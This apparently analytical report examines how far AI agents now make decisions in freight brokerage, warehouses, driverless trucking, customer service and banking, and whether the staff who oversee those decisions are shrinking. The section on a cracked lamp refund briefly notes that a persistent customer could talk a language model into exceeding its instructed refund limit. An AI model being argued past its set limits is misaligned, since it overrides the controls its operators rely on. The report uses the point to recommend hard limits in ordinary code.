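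| 42% fewer unnecessary return trips | Change in an outcome | The number of trips, and how much of the fall the agents caused |
| 92% of one division's shipments run by a planner | Share of shipments | How often staff stepped in, and at which steps |

The 42 per cent drop in wasted trips is the most informative of these figures, because it suggests that decisions became better as well as faster. But C.H. Robinson also began giving carriers daily data on missed pickups, which the carriers use to improve their scheduling. Some of the drop may have come from carriers missing fewer pickups.

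The 92 per cent comes from Jordan Kass, who runs the Managed Solutions division, which acts as an outsourced shipping department for its customers. He told FreightWaves, for *C.H. Robinson's next AI step*, that a system called the Lean AI Planner was driving that share of these customers' shipments "autonomously". The figure covers one part of one division, not all of the company's 37 million shipments. It is also unclear what "driving" a shipment involves. If a shipment needs ten decisions and an employee makes one of them, the whole shipment might still be counted as autonomous. The other 8 per cent could also include the most valuable or difficult freight.

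A second system, the Lean AI Engineer, analyzes the Planner's results for possible improvements. In one of Kass's examples, it finds that a customer sends three small shipments to the same place each week and suggests combining them into one truckload. This is decision support, but Kass also said that the combined system will repair itself when something breaks, without an alert or a person noticing first. If so, employees on the loop would need another way to learn that it had broken.

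C.H. Robinson (2026) tried to measure quality in its own analysis of truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026, published in March. Shipments whose orders and appointments AI handled moved 11 per cent faster on average, and their on-time pickups were 7 per cent better. These associations don't establish that AI caused the differences. If the agents received simpler orders than employees did, their shipments would do better even if the agents added nothing.

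The number of shipments each employee processes may be a better guide to how much work people still do. The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune that employees now process 40 per cent more shipments per person per day, while total employment has fallen. That implies about 29 per cent less employee time per shipment (1 − 1/1.4), which is a large change but much less than 92 or 95 per cent.

DHL Supply Chain, a contract logistics company, also has AI agents that phone people to schedule appointments, ask drivers where they are and coordinate urgent warehouse work, using technology from the start-up HappyRobot. Some of this work, such as booking a slot for a driver, involves decisions, but asking where he is only collects information. DHL (2025) said in a press release that the systems in use "target" hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of minutes of calls a year. Three million minutes,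 for example, would be 50,000 hours, or the working year of about 28 people, which is modest for a global company.

HappyRobot's chief executive told Transport Topics that he wants people to be "guardians of exception", with agents requesting help with problems they can't solve. This works only when the agent can detect the problem, which it could not in the case of the tiles.

### Warehouse robots

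When a customer orders a toothbrush, software in a warehouse with mobile robots chooses the workstation that will handle the order, the shelf to fetch the toothbrush from, the robot that will carry the shelf and the robot's route. Nobody approves the route, and there would be no point in asking anyone to. A worker at the station then takes out the toothbrush, scans it and puts it in a container.

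Errors in this system mostly show up as delays, such as a queue of robots in an aisle, or as mismatches, such as a phone case where the worker expected a toothbrush. Workers and technicians then correct the stock record or free the robot. An inefficient route is harder to notice because the correct item still arrives.

Amazon, which has the best-known robot fleet, announced its millionth robot in the summer of 2025, along with DeepFleet, an AI system that coordinates the robots' movements. An Amazon executive compared DeepFleet to traffic management for a congested city (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The Polish article *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Amazon still had "more than a million" robots in October 2026, in more than 300 facilities. Most of these robots are small platforms that carry shelves. The number of robots is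 a poor measure of automated decisions, because central software can direct many robots, and better software can make more decisions without any new robots.

Project Eluna, an AI system Amazon announced in October 2025, advises warehouse operators but leaves the decisions to them. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) also introduces Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations by February 2026, so counting announcements as deployments would have overstated Amazon's automation.

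Amazon's hiring plans are even harder to interpret. Internal documents obtained by The New York Times estimated that automation could let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033, according to *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026), an Indonesian report. The estimates cover jobs Amazon might otherwise have added as it grew, not planned dismissals. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's ideas and not its overall hiring plan, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*.

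In October 2026, Amazon announced record Christmas hiring, according to Hale (2026) in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*. This is consistent with the leaked estimates, since a company can hire more seasonal workers than ever and still need fewer than it would without robots. Amazon also says that its most advanced warehouses need 30 per cent more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Those employees can keep the robots running without having any say in how the software assigns work.

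### Software that manages people

When a robot brings the next shelf as soon as a worker finishes with the last one, the system sets the worker's pace, as Brad Greenwood, a professor at George Mason University, points out in the Spider's Web article. He, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran used data from 2016 to 2019 to compare injuries in more than 150 Amazon warehouses, with and without robots. Robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones, mainly from strain and repetitive movement. The researchers attributed the increase partly to a faster pace.

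The data are old, and Amazon's current warehouses may be different. But the study shows how the people who monitor the software can miss a bad decision about work. If the system sends shelves slightly too fast, orders go out on time and every measure of output improves, but a worker may develop a sore wrist that is recorded months later in a medical record.

Software can also rate workers. Suppose a warehouse expects each worker to handle 300 items an hour, and one worker averages 270 because her station keeps receiving heavy boxes. A system that compares only the two numbers will rate her as slow. A supervisor who walks past might notice the boxes. But if the supervisor only hands over a warning that the system issued, the system made the decision.

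The clearest evidence on dismissals is several years old. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon told American labour officials that the company's system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity, without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, but that does not show how often they did. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many dismissals the system proposed, how many of those a supervisor investigated and how many a supervisor stopped. Those numbers also matter for the laws that restrict automated dismissal.

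Delivery drivers can face a similar problem. Routing software gives a van driver 150 stops and allows two minutes for each, but 90 of them are in blocks of flats and take three, so the route is an hour and a half too long. If the driver skips lunch and runs, she delivers everything on time, and nothing in the delivery record shows that the estimate was wrong. If she brings back 40 parcels, the error becomes visible, but it may look like her mistake. A dispatcher can help by moving some of her stops to another van, if she feels able to ask.

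### Driverless trucks

A driverless truck makes steering and braking decisions many times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. A safety operator in the cab is a human on the loop, who can take over from the system. When there is no operator in the cab, people can still support the truck remotely.

Crashes are hard to miss, but late braking that doesn't cause one may appear only in the truck's own data. A truck can also be too cautious and stop on the hard shoulder unnecessarily. American rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles. In October 2026, federal regulators allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. An association of independent drivers and several safety groups objected. The Truck Safety Coalition complained that regulators had very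 little information about the technology.

Aurora, one of the leading developers, already carries freight with nobody behind the wheel. In late October it had just over 20 new driverless trucks ready to join its fleet and expected to have 200 in operation by the end of the year. It planned to reach 20 new trucks a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add 80, so about 100 more would have to come from November's production and the existing fleet. Its target of 30,000 trucks by 2030 is far more speculative. Charger Logistics has agreed to take up to 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in 2027 and 2028, but *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, points out that the agreement is not binding.

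Trucks described as "driverless" have sometimes had a person in the cab. Aurora said in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its next fleet would be able to operate without a "partner-requested observer". It launched that fleet by July, according to its quarterly results (Aurora, 2026). An observer who could take the wheel would provide a kind of oversight that one in the passenger seat would not, so readers cannot tell from the word "driverless" alone who could stop the truck.

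Aurora's competitor Kodiak carries freight daily on three routes in Texas, but its chief executive calls these operations pilots. Kodiak planned to remove the safety operators from its trucks between Dallas and Houston in December 2026, according to UA.News' *Kodiak to supply DTL with 75 driverless trucks for US highways*. Its first binding contract for driverless trucks on public highways covers 75 vehicles, starting in 2028.

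California has only recently started to permit tests of heavy autonomous trucks. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved, and the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the state's motor vehicle department over the new rules (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). When Kodiak carried fresh produce from Fresno to Los Angeles in a pilot that autumn, a safety operator sat in the cab for the whole 225 miles.

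## How much of customer service is decided by machines?

Salesforce, an American software company, reported in 2025 that AI handled about half of its customer conversations, and Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported two-thirds. These figures are hard to compare with those for loans or freight because a conversation need not contain a decision. A question about a shop's closing time and a request for a £200 refund each count as one conversation.

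### Answering and deciding

A chatbot makes a decision when it grants a refund, closes an account or rejects a complaint on its own, but not when it only tells a customer a shop's opening hours.

Software can also carry out an action that a person chose. At L'Oréal, an adviser still decides who gets a discount code. To issue one, the adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now types a prompt instead, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

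The US Army's personnel department plans to have AI agents answer routine questions and summarise case histories, while specialists keep the authority to decide on matters such as benefits, according to *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce to Deliver 24/7 AI-Powered Support*, a press release from the supplier, Salesforce. But the agents will also help route cases, so they may influence which ones a specialist sees.

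A wrong answer can have the same effect as a wrong decision. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that she can't return a coat she bought in a sale, when the shop's policy says she can. She loses the money because she never asks for a refund, and a count of formal refusals won't include her case. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a mistake of roughly this kind.

### A cracked lamp

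At nine in the evening, a customer writes in a shop's chat window that her £38 lamp arrived cracked. The software first checks who she is, perhaps by matching her email address to an order and texting a code to her phone. A language model then classifies her message as a damage claim, which determines the rules and tools the model uses next.

The agent looks up the order. The lamp arrived six days ago, the customer has made no other claims this year, and the shop accepts damage claims for 30 days. The agent asks her for a photo, finds a crack in the lamp and sends the payment system a request to refund £38.

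The payment system checks the request against an action limit, say £50 per refund and two refunds per customer per year. The £38 refund goes through. If the lamp had cost £80, the system would have blocked the refund and an employee would have received the case, ideally with a summary so the customer didn't have to repeat herself. The shop might also escalate cases when the customer asks for a person, when the model's interpretation of her request is uncertain, or when she mentions an injury.

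If the shop only instructs the language model never to refund more than £50, the model may misread the order or a persistent customer may talk it into an exception. A limit set in the payment system's ordinary code applies whatever the model writes.

But a limit on refunds doesn't prevent wrongful refusals. If the model fails to detect the crack and refuses the refund, the limit never applies. The shop would need a different rule, such as sending every disputed refusal to an employee. Small errors can also add up, since 1,000 wrongful refunds of £38 cost £38,000 even though each is below the £50 limit. A daily cap on total refunds would help limit that loss.

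### What "resolved" leaves out

Companies often judge these systems by the share of contacts that never reach an employee, which they call containment, deflection or, more favourably, resolution. Smarsh (2026), a software company that uses Salesforce's agents, announced a "self-service deflection rate" of 72 per cent. That rate measures the share of customers its staff did not have to deal with, which could be quite different from the share who got help.

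If an automated system closes 700 of 1,000 customer service cases, the company can report that it resolved 70 per cent of them automatically. But if 140 of those 700 customers return with the same problem within a week and another 60 give up, the system resolved only 500 cases, or 50 per cent.

The returning customers may not lower the reported rate. If the company logs them as 140 new contacts and the system closes 98 of those, the system has closed 798 of 1,140 contacts, which is still 70 per cent. The company could find these customers by matching names and order numbers. The 60 who gave up are harder to find, because in the records they look like satisfied customers who had no reason to write again.

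Even the 500 can include bad decisions, since a customer who believes a wrongful refusal doesn't come back.

Rennyson (2026) argues in *Before you cut your contact center workforce for AI agents* that containment is the easiest number to optimise and the most misleading. His company sells software for monitoring service quality, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose the company above hides the button for reaching an employee, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have used it give up instead. Its containment rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent even though 100 fewer people get help.

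A fair test would apply the same measure to employees, who also close cases that come back.

### The Salesforce survey

Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) surveyed 3,075 customer service staff in 13 countries between 9 March and 4 April 2026. Of these, 85 per cent said their organisation used some kind of AI, and 66 per cent said it used agentic AI, up from 39 per cent a year earlier.

Salesforce sells the kind of product whose adoption it surveyed. Salesforce (2026) reported more than $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its range of AI agents, in its results for the quarter to July 2026. In June, it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, which makes an AI agent for customer service (Salesforce, 2026). Respondents didn't know that Salesforce had commissioned the survey, which removes one source of bias, but the company still chose which results to emphasise. Some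 of the rise from 39 to 66 per cent may also come from the relabelling of older software that Mills complains about.

According to the survey, when organisations use AI to resolve cases, it works autonomously 40 per cent of the time. This excludes cases that staff handle without AI, so if AI were used in half of all cases, it would resolve only 20 per cent of the total by itself. The figure also seems to be based on staff reports rather than system records, and a resolved case could be as simple as a question about opening hours.

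Sixty-six per cent said they measured the accuracy of their AI, so about a third apparently don't. The share that tracked its resolution rate was also 66 per cent.

### Klarna

The next three companies all cut service jobs or announced that they would. They are not typical. Rennyson notes that only about 20 per cent of the service leaders Gartner surveyed had reduced staffing because of AI.

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its new assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reports Klarna's claims that customers now finished in under two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, said the assistant could manage refunds and returns, so some of the chats presumably involved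 decisions, but a count of chats doesn't show how many.

Klarna also said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. That figure is an estimate of workload, and Klarna denied any link with the roughly 700 people it had laid off in 2022, according to TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. Three minutes per chat is plausible if employees used to handle several chats at once, or if most of the questions were easy.

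The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence than the number of chats, because it reflects customers who come back, though not those who give up. Klarna's claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with its staff is harder to assess. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that many of the questions Klarna receives are repetitive and fairly simple. If the assistant answers those and employees get the rest, equal satisfaction could mean that the assistant is worse than employees at answering the same questions.

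In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He promised that there would "be always a human if you want" (CX Today, *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*).

Klarna's return to human staff was smaller than this suggests. It began a pilot that recruited students, professionals and entrepreneurs, partly to replace outsourced workers, but its AI assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries, according to Customer Experience Dive. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "still AI-first" and, apart from hiring freelance service agents, was not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski later said the change need not mean mass rehiring, ITPro reported.

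By November 2025, Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Leggett said customers had complained of generic answers, called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", and wondered whether the savings were partly meant to make the company look good before its stock market listing. Despite the claimed savings, Klarna's accounts showed that quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million.

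That rise is consistent with Klarna's claim, however. Spending grew by 19 per cent while active users grew by 32 per cent, so the cost per user fell by about 10 per cent. But the cost per user could have fallen for other reasons, and the $60 million depends on what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, which outsiders can't observe.

Klarna has since resumed recruiting service staff for complex cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* (July 2026). In November it opened a waiting list for a different assistant, which shops, makes bookings and handles returns for customers (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*). That assistant's work should not count towards the automated share of Klarna's own customer service.

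### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Its AI agents and its employees had each held about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

The agents' half of the conversations may not fully explain a 44 per cent reduction in jobs, because those conversations may be the shorter ones. If each would have occupied an employee for 10 minutes, and each remaining one takes 30, the agents have taken over only a quarter of the work. The other job cuts would then need another explanation, such as employees working faster or customers waiting longer. Benioff also calls Salesforce "customer zero" for Agentforce, so the cuts serve as an advertisement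 for it.

It is also unclear what happened to the 4,000 people whose jobs Salesforce cut. TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* reports that displaced staff moved into sales, consulting and similar work. But according to ChannelNews' *Salesforce Cuts 4,000 Jobs As AI Agents Take Centre Stage*, the company spoke only of "hundreds of employees". If that means fewer than 1,000, it accounts for less than a quarter of the jobs. ChannelNews also notes that a year earlier Benioff had stressed that AI would augment workers, not replace them.

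In August 2026, Benioff said that paid user licences ("seats") for Salesforce's customer service software had increased over the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRM Stock Heads For Best Day In 6 Years*. This suggests that not all of Salesforce's customers were cutting service staff as deeply as Salesforce did, though a company can buy licences for people outside its service department. By the quarter to October, Salesforce (2026) was counting Fin among its own agents.

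Ingka, which operates most Ikea stores, automated a similar share of its enquiries, about 47 per cent. It retrained many employees as interior design advisers instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs, according to IBTimes UK. So the share of enquiries a company automates doesn't determine how many employees it keeps.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank argued that automating simple queries made it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

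Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the union took the bank to the workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank had not been open about call volumes, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot answered 2,000 a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would have had 1,000 extra to answer. But even the bank's figure of 2,000 seems too small to justify 45 redundancies. Divided among 45 employees, it is about nine calls a day each, or one every 50 minutes in a 37.5-hour week. Perhaps the bank expected the bot to take over more calls later.

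On 21 August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", apologised to the staff, and let them choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving (HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It also began reviewing its internal processes, according to The Market Online.

The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs, and said the 45 workers had already endured weeks of needless stress (The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). The bank admitted only to a bad estimate. It could keep the staff without withdrawing the bot, so the reversal is weak evidence about how well the bot dealt with callers.

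### Getting through to a person

Many companies make the same promise as Klarna. In the Salesforce survey, 77 per cent of companies with customer-facing AI reportedly let customers ask for a person at any point. The rest apparently don't, though consumer law may eventually force some of them to offer this option.

However, this is what service staff say about their employers' policies, and a customer who asks for a person may not reach one. Suppose 200 customers ask in one day. The chatbot prompts them to try one more answer, and 50 do so and never join the queue. Another 40 hang up while waiting in the queue. Only 110, or 55 per cent, speak to an employee, even though the company allows everyone to ask.

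Staff may also overestimate how much their customers trust AI. In the same survey, 65 per cent said their customers fully trusted it. But under 44 per cent of consumers trust AI to handle their customer service needs, according to research by Metrigy. Salesforce cites that research alongside its own and acknowledges the gap.

Metrigy also found that AI customer service had exceeded the expectations of 73 per cent of healthcare consumers, 69 per cent in financial services and 64 per cent in retail. This is encouraging, but low expectations are easy to exceed, and the figures don't separate customers who wanted a quick answer from those who wanted to speak to a person. For customers who wanted a person, the useful numbers are how many asked for one, how many reached one and how long they waited. Phone and chat systems can record all of these, so companies could publish them alongside their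 resolution rates.

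## Are there fewer people overseeing these systems?

Banks, freight firms and service departments are reducing, or plan to reduce, the number of people who handle individual loans, shipments and complaints. It is much less clear whether they also employ fewer people to check the software, because they rarely publish how many they employ for this. Three kinds of staff are relevant, and a single headcount combines them.

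*Caseworkers*, such as underwriters, freight planners and call-centre staff, made the decisions before software did. *Reviewers* look at decisions the software has made or proposed. They approve cases, handle escalations or sample finished decisions. *Control staff* work in risk, compliance and audit, and examine both the software and the reviewers. They might test whether a credit model treats older applicants fairly, or whether reviewers open the files they sign off.

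Most published job cuts affect caseworkers. Salesforce cut jobs held by people who dealt with customers, and Commonwealth Bank tried to do the same. A company making such cuts could double the number of people who review automated decisions in the same year and still reduce its total headcount.

### Cuts made, planned and predicted

Many of the best-known numbers describe jobs that still exist.

| Employer | Number | Status in late 2026 |
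|---|---|---|
| C.H. Robinson | 12,858 employees in spring 2025, 11,471 a year later | Done |
| Barclays | 5,000 jobs by the end of 2026 | About 1,000 gone by June, the rest planned |
| Citi | 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026 | Plan under way |
| DBS | 10% of staff over three years | Plan from 2025 |
| Standard Chartered | Over 15% of corporate function roles by 2030 | Plan |
| Nordea | Up to 1,500 jobs | Plan |
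| HSBC | About 20,000 jobs | Under consideration |
| European banks together | Over 200,000 jobs in five years | Forecast by Morgan Stanley |

HSBC's number is the least certain of the company figures. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reported in May 2026 that the bank was considering the cuts, assuming AI would help it shrink its middle and back offices, which process and check transactions. Later in the year, The Straits Times' *HSBC reorganises India support roles, impacting hundreds of jobs* still said only that the changes could affect about 20,000 roles, or 10 per cent of the workforce. HSBC was by then moving finance jobs between Indian cities, such as from Pune to Chennai, but those jobs had been relocated, not automated.

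A smaller HSBC proposal could affect oversight more directly. The bank plans to cut nearly 70 per cent of the financial advisers in its British wealth business and about half of the management and specialist positions, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *HSBC plans deep job cuts in UK wealth management business*. The advisers are caseworkers, but the managers and specialists may include people who check the advice.

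Standard Chartered's planned job cuts could also affect control staff. Choudhury, Wee and Wong report in *StanChart planning to lay off thousands of support staff amid AI push* that the bank's "corporate functions" include risk management and regulatory compliance. This category had 52,271 people at the end of 2025, so a 15 per cent cut would remove about 7,800 jobs. But the bank has almost 82,000 employees, according to CNA's *StanChart to cut more than 7,000 jobs as bank steps up AI*. The category therefore covers nearly two-thirds of the bank, and the cuts could leave every risk manager in place. Bill Winters, the chief executive, expects the biggest effect in back-office centres such as Chennai and Warsaw.

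Winters was more reassuring in November, when he said that Standard Chartered had automated about 25,000 roles over 11 years and replaced them with others, leaving the total at about 100,000, according to 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026). His total is higher than the 82,000, perhaps because he included contractors. He didn't say what the replacement roles were, so the bank could have gained about 2,500 overseers if a tenth of those roles involved checking software, or none if they were all in sales.

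The Straits Times' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-fuelled push to lower costs* (2026) reports that Barclays expects about 60 per cent of its cuts to come from support functions, including software developers. Developers don't fit any of the three groups, but a reviewer who finds a faulty rule needs a developer to fix it. The chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", and Barclays doesn't attribute every lost job to it.

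Whether the decisions continue after a job cut matters more for oversight than the reason for the cut. If a bank dismisses its car loan team and stops offering car loans, no loans go unchecked, but if it still offers them, software or fewer people must handle the applications.

Some people doubt that the large cuts will happen. In the Bloomberg article carried by The Business Times, Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation, a trade group, said that labour shortages and strong unions may lead European banks to retrain staff instead. A Danish union leader saw no connection between Nordea's plan and what AI can do. J.P. Gownder of Forrester said that productivity statistics don't yet show the boom he would expect if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. He also complained about the lack of detailed data on how AI changes bankers' work.

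### A freight broker with fewer people and more freight

The headcount that C.H. Robinson publishes every quarter has fallen. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson recognized for putting AI to work moving freight*, an article about an award, puts the drop at 20 per cent between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025.

Not all of that drop came from automation. The freight market was weak and revenue was largely flat for most of the period, according to FreightWaves' *At C.H. Robinson, improved profitability, productivity and a lot fewer workers*. The company also sold its European road freight business in February 2025, which moved the employees there to a new employer. It gave the sale as one of the main reasons for its lower personnel costs that year.

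The next year's figures are better evidence because the sale was already complete. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that average headcount fell by another 10.8 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In its North American trucking division, headcount fell 11.6 per cent while volume rose 1.5 per cent, so each employee accounted for about 15 per cent more freight (1.015/0.884). This is only a rough guide to how much more freight each person overseeing the agents must cover, because the headcount includes salespeople and managers as well as those who correct the agents' mistakes.

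Among the other divisions, headcount fell 16.6 per cent in international forwarding but only 1.2 per cent in "All Other and Corporate", from 3,139 to 3,101. The smaller fall doesn't establish that the company mostly spared its control staff. "All Other and Corporate" presumably includes central departments such as legal and audit, but it also includes a fresh produce business and the Managed Solutions division, and hiring in either could have hidden a cut in the central departments.

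In 2025 C.H. Robinson's chief financial officer said that annual staff turnover in the low to mid teens would let the company shrink mainly by not replacing people who leave. At 13 per cent a year, a company that replaces nobody loses about a quarter of its staff in two years. C.H. Robinson has also paid people to leave. Its severance and related costs were $26.8 million in the first half of 2026, up from $5.1 million a year earlier.

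C.H. Robinson offered one round of voluntary buyouts to a "limited group of leaders". About 160 people received the offer and roughly 26 accepted, according to an unnamed source in FreightWaves' *Headcount falls at C.H. Robinson as automation, AI reshape brokerage*. Losing 26 people hardly changes a total of 12,000, but it could change oversight if they ran the teams that handle exceptions. The article also paraphrases the company as saying that processes which once needed significant human involvement now need only limited human oversight, an unusually direct statement that doesn't include the number of overseers.

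A caption in the article gives the fall in headcount as 29 per cent in one year, but the figures in the text show a fall from 14,990 in early 2024 to 12,085 in late 2025, which is 19 per cent over nearly two years.

### What service leaders told Gartner

Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders worldwide in September and October 2025. Thirty-one per cent had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027, while 63 per cent were shrinking their teams through attrition. Rennyson's figure of about 20 per cent, also from Gartner, covers only leaders who had already reduced staffing. It may come from a different survey, so subtracting it from the 31 per cent would not show how many had only planned layoffs.

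As with the surveys of banks, these figures are not shares of jobs, so a manager of 20 people counts as much as a manager of 5,000.

Attrition may weaken oversight more than a layoff of the same size. A company that lays off ten people can choose to keep those who know the most about refunds, but with attrition it loses whoever finds another job first.

Gartner also found that 85 per cent of leaders were adding tasks to frontline jobs and 75 per cent were moving staff into new roles within the service department. Some of the new work may be checking AI, but the published results don't include a figure for it. Even a count of the people who do it could be misleading. If 40 employees each spend 15 minutes a day reading a chatbot's replies, the company can claim 40 reviewers, but together they do ten hours of reviewing a day, little more than one full-time job.

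### What caseworkers notice

Caseworkers can find errors that nobody asked them to look for. Suppose an update makes a bank's fraud software block every card payment at one chain of petrol stations. A branch employee hears about it from three customers in one morning and calls head office, although monitoring the software isn't part of her job. If the customers unblock their cards by text message instead, they don't speak to anyone who could connect the cases.

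Barclays has reduced the number of employees per branch by around 10 per cent, and better technology for customers has cut its call-centre volumes by 10 per cent in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026). Customers who no longer need to call are probably happier, but the bank also has fewer conversations in which an employee might hear about a fault.

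This loss is easy to exaggerate. Caseworkers also make mistakes, and a busy one may treat the three blocked cards as bad luck. A program that counts blocked payments by shop could find the fault before the branch opens, but someone would have to think of writing it.

Caseworkers also become reviewers. Someone who has assessed 5,000 loans knows that a teacher's income rarely doubles in June, and would question a file that shows it doubling. The entry-level work that builds this knowledge is also easy to automate. The Straits Times notes that banks in India are using AI to check loan documents and reconcile accounts, the tasks that used to give graduates their first jobs there. Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner at McKinsey, said in June that banks were cutting their intakes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. That figure is the top of a range, and many junior analysts never become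 reviewers anyway.

A smaller intake affects reviewing only after a delay. Suppose a bank used to hire 90 graduates a year, and one in ten became a reviewer after five years. That gave it nine new reviewers a year, enough to replace the nine who left. If it now hires 30, the number of reviewers will stay level for five years, and then the bank will have only three new reviewers a year to replace the nine who leave. It could recruit from elsewhere, and some reviewers might do better with a background in statistics than in lending. But if the bank tracks only its headcount, it will notice the shortage too late to train replacements.

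### Ten reviewers, before and after

The number of reviewers can also stay the same while each becomes responsible for many more decisions. At a hypothetical lender, underwriters and reviewers can each read 100 applications a month. Over two years, applications grow by a fifth and the share decided by software alone rises from 40 to 90 per cent.

| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 12,000 |
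| Decided by software alone | 4,000 | 10,800 |
| Decided by underwriters | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Underwriters | 60 | 12 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 10 |
| Automated decisions per reviewer | 400 | 1,080 |
| Review coverage | 25% | 9% |
| Share of all applications that a person reads | 70% | 18% |

Each reviewer is now responsible for 2.7 times as many automated decisions, and coverage has dropped from 25 per cent to less than 10 per cent, even though the lender has not cut any reviewers. The lender could hire five more and announce a 50 per cent increase in oversight staff, but coverage would still be only 14 per cent. To keep coverage at 25 per cent, it would need 27 reviewers. It would still save money, because the total number of underwriters and reviewers would fall from 70 to 39.

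The last row of the table shows the effect of losing the underwriters. Suppose a credit reference agency starts to confuse people who share a name, and the mistake affects 20 of the lender's applicants a month. If the errors fall at random, a person would once have read about 14 of those files and would now read fewer than four. People would now read more of them if the software were good at referring unusual files.

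### Is anyone counting the reviewers?

None of the job-cut announcements above includes the number of reviewers, and good public counts of them are hard to find. Regulators could push the number up. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the European Union, has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers provide enough oversight. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said in the same Bloomberg article that people should check AI's work at many points in a process, not only at the end. A bank that followed this advice would probably need more reviewers.

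But her colleague Alain Otaegui says the technology already exists to fully automate some compliance tasks, such as "know your customer" identity checks. He wants banks to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". That minimum could be far fewer people than do the work now.

His example also shows why a bank's compliance headcount would not tell us whether fewer people oversee its systems. An employee who compares passports with selfies works in the compliance department, but she decides individual cases, so she is a caseworker. A bank could automate 500 jobs like hers and keep all its auditors, or dismiss half its auditors and hide the cut by hiring more people to compare passports.

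There is equally little evidence of new oversight jobs. Bank executives told the EBA that they need new talent to use AI tools, but those people would not necessarily check the tools.

### What machine counts measure

Security companies sometimes compare the number of "machine identities" in a business with the number of employees. A machine identity is a login credential, such as a key or certificate, that lets one piece of software connect to another. These credentials usually outnumber employees by a wide margin, but most don't belong to anything that makes decisions about customers, so the ratio doesn't measure how many automated systems each employee supervises.

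The shop whose AI agent refunded a cracked lamp might give that agent separate credentials for the order database, the payment system, stored photographs and email. A test copy of the agent would need four more, giving the shop eight machine identities for one decision-maker. The program that backs up the shop's files every night also has an identity, though it makes no decisions about customers. A bank's fraud software, by contrast, could use a single credential to decide on ten million payments a day.

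The ratio can also rise because security improves. If ten programs share a password and the security team gives each its own key, the number of identities goes from one to ten, but the programs make the same decisions as before.

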